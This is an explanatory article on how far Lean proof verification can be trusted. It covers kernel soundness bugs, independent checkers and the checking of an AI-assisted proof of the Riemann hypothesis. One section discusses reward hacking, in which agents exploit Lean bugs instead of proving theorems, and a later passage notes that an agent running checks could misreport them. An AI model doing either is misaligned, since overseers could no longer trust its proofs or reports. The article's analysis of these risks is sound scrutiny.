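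Lean lets people define a new type by listing the ways to build its objects. A family tree, for example, could be defined as a name and a list of smaller family trees, one for each child. This type is nested because its definition uses family trees inside another type, the list. To check a nested type, the kernel first generates a simpler auxiliary type. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that if the definition contained a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. An expression that broke the typing rules could go undetected there, and a proof could use it to derive a contradiction.

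People who write Lean in the normal way can't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates source code into the kernel's language, also checks the parameter. The disproof bypassed the front end by using metaprogramming to send its own definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

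On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it that day in version 4.32.2. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists all earlier versions as vulnerable, along with a test release of 4.33. De Moura names no genuine theorem whose proof relied on the bug, and a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to have done so. The Fermat formalization started on Lean 4.30, which had the bug, but its team later moved it to 4.33, which has the fix.

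The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol less than a week before the Collatz report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI that specializes in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), three of the resulting repairs fixed soundness problems and a fourth may have done so. Including Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug, these release notes describe five confirmed soundness problems.

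### A fault in compiled code

In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of flaw, which allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can evaluate a function by working through its logical definition step by step, or by compiling it to machine code and running that, which is much faster. A tactic called `native_decide` accepts the compiled code's result as a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that for one function, which cuts a piece out of a text, the two methods gave different results on extreme inputs. Lean could therefore prove a contradiction, and from that any theorem.

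The company came across the flaw while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had it. Lean's developers fixed an underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch five days later, in time for version 4.34.

The kernel worked correctly throughout. `native_decide` adds an axiom that the compiled result is right, and `#print axioms` lists it next to the three standard ones. Anthropic's proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the zeta function result use only the three standard axioms, so this flaw can't have affected them.

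### Could Lean's logic be at fault?

De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the program and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". Programmers can repair such a mistake, and proofs that don't exploit it normally pass the repaired kernel. A fault in the logic would be far more serious, because even a program that implemented the logic perfectly would accept false theorems. Bertrand Russell found such a fault in mathematics in 1901, when he considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The rules of the time allowed the definition, so mathematicians had to change them. As Hales explains, set theory now has axioms that exclude such sets, while type theory, the basis of Lean, treats the definition as a syntax error.

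The evidence for Lean's logic comes from comparing it with set theory. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach them. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows more precisely that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when ZFC with these cardinals proves it. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so anyone who trusts that set theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic in a proof of it.

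Source code can also mislead readers when neither the logic nor the kernel is at fault. For example, if a file redefines `+` to add an extra 1, then 2 + 2 = 5 is true in that file. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven small files, all of which compile. Three use misleading definitions, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept the results, so only someone who reads the definitions can notice the problem. Two others rely on extra axioms or a placeholder, which `#print axioms` reveals, and one skips the kernel, which a recheck exposes.

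### Would an agent look for a bug instead of a proof?

If training rewards an agent whenever Lean accepts its proof, the agent might learn to exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, which AI researchers call reward hacking. One working exploit would earn the reward on every problem, including those whose statements are false. Xena mentions this as one of the arguments for giving Lean proofs little weight, though Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle.

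Models can find such bugs, and they helped Hulin, Kumar, Selsam and Trail of Bits do so. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, calls it a theoretical concern that agents might exploit such bugs unasked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). He has not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" in which a person made an agent look sneaky.

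The Collatz disproof comes closest to evidence against him. It was clearly no accident, because the older nanoda wrongly accepted the same expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report. De Moura's account doesn't include Kumar's instructions to the model, so it can't establish that the model looked for a bug on its own initiative.

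Breitner's statement covers only what he has seen, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed for a while. People would probably discover one in a published proof eventually, because a repaired kernel would reject the proof when someone rechecked it. Exploits during training could be easier to miss, since most of those proofs are never published. A laboratory could test for them by mixing some false statements into the training problems. If Lean accepted a proof of one, the agent would have found a bug.

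### Checking the proof as inert data

Compiling a Lean project also runs the code in it. Buzzard put Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. Such code could also interfere with the kernel, which normally runs in the same process and shares its memory. Exploiting the bug Hulin found required a hostile program inside that process.

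Exporting the proof removes this risk. A tool writes the finished definitions and proofs to a data file, and a checker reads the file in a separate process, where none of the project's code runs. Comparator works this way, and three of the five soundness problems in the release notes don't affect its users. The other two, including the Collatz bug, still do, because the faulty definition is part of the exported data. To catch those, a user needs a second checker without the same bug. The sample settings in Lean's documentation leave nanoda, a second checker, switched off, but Comparator's public website has run it by default since the Collatz bug.

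Version 4.35, released in October, made these checks easier to run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel handles memory more strictly, so if something corrupts its memory, it stops instead of returning a wrong answer.

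### Two checkers with the same fault

The chance that two checkers both accept a false proof is the chance that the first accepts it multiplied by the chance that the second accepts it *given that the first did*. Suppose each accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both accept about one in a million. If the second accepts a tenth of the false proofs that the first accepts, both accept one in 10,000. If the second is an exact copy of the first, it accepts all the same false proofs, so the rate stays at one in 1,000.

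In July lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of type definitions followed the official kernel's. Nanoda checked the parameter that the kernel missed, but it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had already fixed in a newer version. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs.

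Multiplying small probabilities is reasonable only for mistakes that arise by chance. Someone looking for an exploit can choose an expression that defeats both checkers, as happened with the Collatz disproof. The risk then depends on how often each checker has any usable bug. If each has one 10% of the time, independently, both have one 1% of the time. This is still an improvement, but far smaller than the one-in-a-million figure suggests.

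There is some evidence that checkers tend to share faults. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs 36 checkers, written in languages as varied as Rust, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the other checkers accept at least one, and six accept the same one. Some of the six are variants of one another, which explains part of the overlap. The rest suggests that different programmers, or the AI models they use, get the same difficult rule wrong.

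Lean4lean now rejects all 97 too, including tests based on the Collatz exploit. But it also rejects seven of the valid proofs, among them a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Rejecting a valid proof wastes time but doesn't let a false theorem through.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compares keeping full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. He prefers a smaller kernel. Isabelle builds definitions like the family tree on a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in handling them can't produce a contradiction.

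Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam's AI had found. A second checker can therefore catch errors that the kernel misses, although here an AI had found them first. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel is harder to answer, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of machinery he wants to keep out of the kernel. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's rules, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

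### Con-leche, a checker with its own proof

Another approach is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps within set theory. After a few weeks it could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers every run. Claude wrote the program and the proof in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a model in set theory. In the model, each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. A statement is also a type in Lean, so a true statement becomes a set with a member, and a false one becomes the empty set. Con-leche therefore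 cannot accept a proof of a false statement, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

The argument assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Relying on Lean's official kernel alone to check con-leche's proof might seem circular, since a kernel bug could hide a mistake in it. The Arena also includes the con-leche project among its tests, and nanoda accepts it.

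Con-leche needs about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and it finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so its proof doesn't make it slow. In the Arena it accepts none of the invalid proofs, but it gives no verdict on three of them and six of the valid ones. A mathematician whose proof gets no verdict would need another checker.

The proof applies to con-leche's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version that relies on Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory and large numbers. Either the compiled version or the runtime could contain a bug. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported one in the runtime. Running a formally verified compression program on many generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The program's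 proof did not cover the runtime.

Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. An error in the algorithm would affect both programs, but con-leche's proof covers the algorithm. The programs use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to contain the same bug.

Carneiro began a similar project with lean4lean, which he described in *Lean4Lean* (2024). By August 2026 its proof of consistency did not yet cover type definitions, and de Moura writes that completing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October he expected the verification to be finished within a few months. Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, so it is a weak independent check on that kernel, but verifying it would reveal more about the kernel than con-leche's proof does.

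### What people still have to trust

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He reassures mathematicians who are used to set theory that they can translate their work into Lean's type theory and back. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) reports that the deeper concern, which Tao shares, is that if AI both writes and checks proofs in bulk, mathematicians may lose the ability to judge for themselves why a proof holds and whether the whole chain of checking is sound.

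Even with all the new checkers in use, trusting a Lean proof still means assuming that set theory is consistent and that compilers, runtimes and processors work correctly. The export tool also has to write out the theorem that the project proved, and someone has to read the statement and its definitions. Lean's developers want to verify parts of the compiler next. That would leave less to take on trust, but people would still have to do the reading.

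The size of new projects may be the more immediate problem. De Moura writes that a project on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem already has more than 50 million lines, about 20 times as many as Mathlib, and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. Hales mentions a plan to formalize all known mathematics, whose founder speaks of the next trillion lines. Mathlib's exported file in the Arena is 5.9 gigabytes. At the same size per line, a billion lines would need about 2,400 gigabytes, and a trillion would need about 2.4 million. Computing time is less of an obstacle, because at con-leche's speed one machine with enough memory could check a billion lines in about 11 hours. De Moura says the present method won't work for projects of this size, and his team is working on a more compact file format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

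## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had worked through Claude's August bound on the zeta function's zeros. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge's announcement was four pages long and came without a paper. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code and hardly any comments. Within about a day, several groups outside Anthropic had confirmed that it was correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

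### What Alpöge and Claude did

According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge's announcement includes a timeline from 6 October, the day OpenAI released 722 papers, to 16 November. The timeline starts with an OpenAI result that used an idea from Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's method proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis about the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. It constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution with high multiplicity, meaning each solution counts as a zero many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros counted this way, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

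Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he steered the work from a simple test case towards a similar situation for the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand if X is a million.

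An expert guided this work much more closely than most of the runs in this field. Alpöge worked with Claude repeatedly over months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a comparison by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Much less is public about the run itself. Tao writes that Alpöge used an internal AI model. The public accounts don't describe the scaffold, the number of agents, the prompts or the cost, which would help show how much of the result depended on Alpöge's guidance. If Claude used as many output tokens per line of Lean as in the Fermat run, writing the code alone would have taken about eight billion tokens, but the two projects may have worked quite differently.

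Alpöge at first explained the missing paper by saying that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke and put the real length at 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody was going to referee a proof of either length. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects any cynical reading of the timing, but the company had a commercial interest in the result, so it matters that outsiders could check it.

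### Is the statement right?

In his post on Xena eight days before the release, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean project, particularly one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The people who checked Alpöge's proof used these questions as their criteria.

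The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib had contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis since long before anyone could prove it:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
    -- names a statement without claiming that it is true
  ∀ (s : ℂ)
    -- for every complex number s,
  (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    -- if s is a zero of the zeta function
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    -- and is not one of the easy zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on
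  (_ : s ≠ 1),
    -- and is not the point 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2
    -- then its real part is one half
```

The explanations after the double hyphens are not in Mathlib's file, and Lean ignores them. The list of easy zeros starts at −2 because n can be 0. The definition excludes the point 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Lean reads 1/2 as an ordinary fraction because the real part is a real number. If these were natural numbers, Lean would round the result of the division down to 0.

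A good way to test such a definition is to remove each condition and see what changes, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does. Without the condition about −2(n + 1), the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't one half. Removing `s ≠ 1` makes no difference. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give the zeta function the value (γ − ln 4π)/2 ≈ −0.977 at s = 1, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Since this value isn't 0, 1 doesn't count as a zero even without the condition.

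That was partly luck. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built the definition, explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the value at 1 comes from Lean's rule that 1/0 = 0. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been false, and no proof of the real theorem could have established it.

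A reader who doesn't want to rely on Mathlib's zeta function can look instead at Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and involves only divisors, logarithms and the constant γ. It states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n). For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,900. The inequality fails for 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, against a limit of about 19,237. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, also yields Robin's inequality. This statement also passed a full run of Comparator.

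The release contains four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis for the zeta function, and the other three generalize it to Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply the terms of the zeta sum by a repeating pattern of numbers. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes split between those with remainder 1 and those with remainder 3 when divided by 4.

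These three statements need more care because Alpöge and Claude supplied them. One says that every zero whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. It would have been false if it had included zeros with real part 0. For example, the pattern 1, 0 gives 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 1/2ˢ)ζ(s). The first factor is 0 at s = 0 and at regular intervals of about 9.06 above and below it, and all these zeros have real part 0. That mistake would have been discovered, because nobody could have proved the statement. But if a mistake had made the theorem too narrow, for example by limiting it to the zeta function, it would have been true but much weaker, and only a reader would have noticed.

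Together the five statements take about twenty lines. They establish the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, although some mathematicians use the name for much broader families.

### Does the code compile?

To compile a project, Lean translates every file into its internal language and checks it. An error anywhere would mean that the chain of lemmas is incomplete. With 17 million lines to compile, the difficulty is mostly hardware. The build takes 21 hours on a powerful rented server, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

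Andrew Sutherland at MIT finished compiling all 175,187 files on the day of the announcement, with no errors. He lists the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and their builds all produced the same export of the proof, so a faulty or tampered computer is unlikely to explain the result.

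Sutherland also checked two things that a successful build doesn't cover. An altered definition in Mathlib could make a false theorem easy to prove, so he compared the 8,322 Mathlib files that the project used with the official ones, byte for byte, and found them identical. He then listed the axioms. The five theorems use only the three standard ones, and the project declares none of its own.

Volunteers also repeated the build in a sandbox, in case the code was hostile, and got exactly the same export.

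### Does it prove that statement?

The release's main file contains the line `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. Its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere, so the line alone doesn't show that the hypothesis was proved. If a project defined `riemannZeta` to equal 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros and the hypothesis would hold automatically, but the line in the main file would look the same.

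Comparator rules this out by matching the project against a file that the project's author didn't control:

1. Someone writes a reference file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
2. An export tool turns the reference file and the project into two data files that contain every definition in full.
3. Comparator finds the theorem of the same name in each data file and confirms that the two statements are identical, along with the definitions they use, the definitions behind those, and so on down to the foundations.
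4. It confirms that the project's proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the project's data file to one or more kernels, which check the proof.

With the false zeta function, the third step would fail, because the reference file contains Mathlib's definition and the project's data file contains another.

Volunteers from the Lean community wrote the reference file. Its export contains about 52,000 definitions and theorems and takes up 351 megabytes, compared with 61.6 gigabytes for the export of the whole proof. The smaller export contains everything that can affect the meaning of the five statements, and nearly all of that is Mathlib. On the first day, Comparator's matching step and a separate program for the same task, a mode of con-leche, both confirmed that the statements agreed.

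Comparator doesn't check whether the reference file states the right theorem. If someone had written `s.re = 1 / 3` in both the reference file and the proof, the two statements would still match. A person therefore has to check the reference statement before the comparison is useful.

### Is the proof valid?

The proof could still be wrong if Lean has a soundness bug, like the one that allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Maier writes that parts of Alpöge's code use tactics that skip the checks in Lean's front end, as the Collatz disproof did, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The project uses Lean 4.33.1, which includes the fix for the Collatz bug. That version still had the fault in compiled code that Trail of Bits had reported, but a proof that uses the fault needs an extra axiom, and Alpöge's proof has none.

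By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had results from four checkers:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files, one at a time |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole exported proof, in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Accepted the whole exported proof, in just over three minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

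Several other attempts neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 didn't support one type in the proof, and the version of lean4lean in the same package couldn't read files from the older Lean. None of these programs found an error, and newer or matching versions later accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's servers, starting from the archive that Alpöge had published. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four parts of the check finished without errors on 21 November. The 175,187 files compiled, and the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted all the files when Rubinstein replayed them, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems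 that the five results depend on. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log so that others can repeat the check.

The same day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof meets all four of Buzzard's criteria. The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof and notes that the checkers worked from an export of it.

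The published accounts seem to conflict on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The certification lists it among the programs that had done so, but Maier writes that its runs on the full export were still unfinished the next morning, as was Comparator's last step. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. The accounts may refer to different runs. The discrepancy matters little, since the official kernel had already accepted every file separately, and nanoda and con-leche had each accepted the whole export.

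Claude was also involved in much of the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, and Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision. An agent that runs a check can misreport it, as the earlier cases show, but other people can repeat everything here. Sutherland published the export, the logs and the commands, along with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the export. People wrote nanoda and the official kernel long before this proof. Claude's involvement could have hidden an error only if several established programs had failed on the same proof, on many people's machines. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything suspicious was practically zero.

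### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers soon tried to shrink the proof by deleting everything the five theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this could have removed at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original, and the readable edition has about 300,000, with explanations and a guide to the files.

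Deleting unused code doesn't remove duplicate lemmas, because each copy is used somewhere. The Fermat proof written by agents had thousands of duplicates, and Alpöge's code probably had the same problem. Alpöge has said he expects most of his code to be unnecessary. Rewriting can replace many special lemmas with one general lemma, and a better approach to the proof can make whole sections of the argument unnecessary.

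For people who want to check the proof, the difference is large:

| | Original | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 175,187 | 792 |
| Lines of code | about 17 million | about 76,000 |
| Time to build | 21 hours on a powerful server | 1 to 2 hours with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already built |

A mathematician with a good desktop computer can now compile the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without anyone's help. Buzzard needed a machine from Anthropic to compile the Fermat proof, which was awkward because his check was meant to be independent.

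On 26 November, Rubinstein also ran the complete Comparator procedure on the compact edition. After five hours, Comparator had confirmed that the five theorems match the reference file, and all six kernels that come with Lean had accepted the proof. The university's servers don't allow Comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran it without one, but Sutherland's runs in a sandbox gave the same result.

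The five statements are the same in both versions, character for character, but the versions use different releases of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions were identical but some deeper ones had changed. Nobody had formally proved the two sets of definitions equivalent. Such changes are a normal part of maintaining a library, and each version has passed its own checks, so they are no reason to doubt either version. But a strict reader has to judge the statement in each version separately.

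Shortening the proof didn't change how much people have to read to trust it, which is still about twenty lines. The shorter version helps people who want to understand *why* the theorem is true, though at 300,000 lines it is still more than a tenth of the size of Mathlib. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, by scaling down the 250,000 pages in Alpöge's announcement. With the corrected figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code contains more mathematics per line and prose doesn't shrink at the same rate.

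### How much of the proof people can explain

Tao ranked three results from 20 November from most to least "digested". The proof of blowup for the Euler equations came first because people can read it. The one for the Navier–Stokes equations without force came second because its strategy was clear but the paper still needed work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

The proof's overall structure soon became clear. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated guide that links each step to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar steps. The estimate concerns the difference between a sum over the primes up to y and its expected value. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference, and the wave's height grows like y to the power of the zero's real part. At y = 10²⁰, a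 zero on the critical line (real part 0.5) adds a wave with height proportional to √y = 10¹⁰. A zero with real part 0.6 would add one proportional to y^0.6 = 10¹², a hundred times as much, and the ratio would grow with y.

The hard part of the proof shows that certain weighted combinations of such sums never rise much above √y over long stretches of numbers, arbitrarily far out. The next step isolates the wave of a single zero. If that zero lay to the right of the critical line, its wave would eventually exceed this bound, so no such zero exists. An upper bound is enough because the wave rises as well as falls. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero to the left would have a partner to the right, which rules out zeros on the left too.

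The two easier steps have also passed a separate check, in which the guide's makers assumed the estimate and had Lean confirm that the hypothesis follows from it. The difficulty is therefore in the estimate, which uses the chains of theta lifts and a lot of modern number theory. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the field's work from the last 50 years.

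Rubinstein has gone further towards a version of the proof that people could read. His first draft of a working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, appeared on 21 November and had 164 pages; a second, a day later, had 265. The second draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright.

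These hypotheses are gaps in the explanation, not in the proof, because the Lean code assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. The guide marks where a reader still has to rely on the code. It could also contain errors. Bastounis and colleagues found that the prose and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result differ in places, and errors are probably more likely in a guide that models reconstructed from 17 million uncommented lines.

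The second draft was still the current version when Rubinstein added the results for the shortened proof on 26 November. Around the same time, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a definitive exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for this problem too. Alpöge plans to write the argument up properly and give talks about it. Other mathematicians have already begun explaining it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of people crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof.

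### Is a checked proof enough?

Almost everyone who has followed the checks accepts that the theorem is true, but they disagree about whether the Lean code does what mathematicians want a proof to do.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Someone who follows a proof, they say, has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on another person's word, and the ideas in the proof can support further work. A formal proof can guarantee that a theorem is true without providing any ideas that a person can grasp. They accept that informal proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on one another for tools from outside their own fields, but they think a proof is special because people can, at least in principle, check it for themselves.

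The Lean proof arguably satisfies part of this. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checks, and someone who knows Lean can read the statement in about an hour. That person relies on software but no longer has to believe Anthropic or the Lean community. They still don't get a reason they could explain to a colleague at a blackboard, which seems to be what De Toffoli and Duede care about most.

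Another event on 20 November suggests that intelligibility can't replace checking either. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, a year earlier than planned because of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had already spent months on it. Readers used AI models to find problems in the draft, and Vakil updated the post within about eight hours. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo considers the manuscript far from ready. The draft may contain ideas that mathematicians can use even if the proof fails, whereas Alpöge's code settled the question before anyone could say what ideas it used.

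Many mathematicians seem content to treat verifying the proof and understanding it as separate achievements. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, but says that mathematicians won't be satisfied with 17 million lines and that distilling the ideas will take years. Kakaes predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The Lean community certified only the proof's correctness and looks forward to other people explaining the ideas.

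A more practical worry is that an unreadable solution could do harm. In September Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a mostly AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He argued that the answer would have little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work, and that the value lay in what mathematicians would learn by solving the problem. The same could happen with the Riemann hypothesis if people lose interest now that they know the answer. There is little sign of this so far, but the release was only two weeks ago, and the novelty will wear off.

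For the Riemann hypothesis, however, just knowing that it is true is useful, because thousands of published results assume it or its generalized form. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis held. Results that assume the hypothesis only for the zeta function or for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an unproved assumption, whether or not anyone can explain the proof. Results that assume it for wider families of functions still do. Alpöge expects his method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers one of these families, but he has not yet done so.
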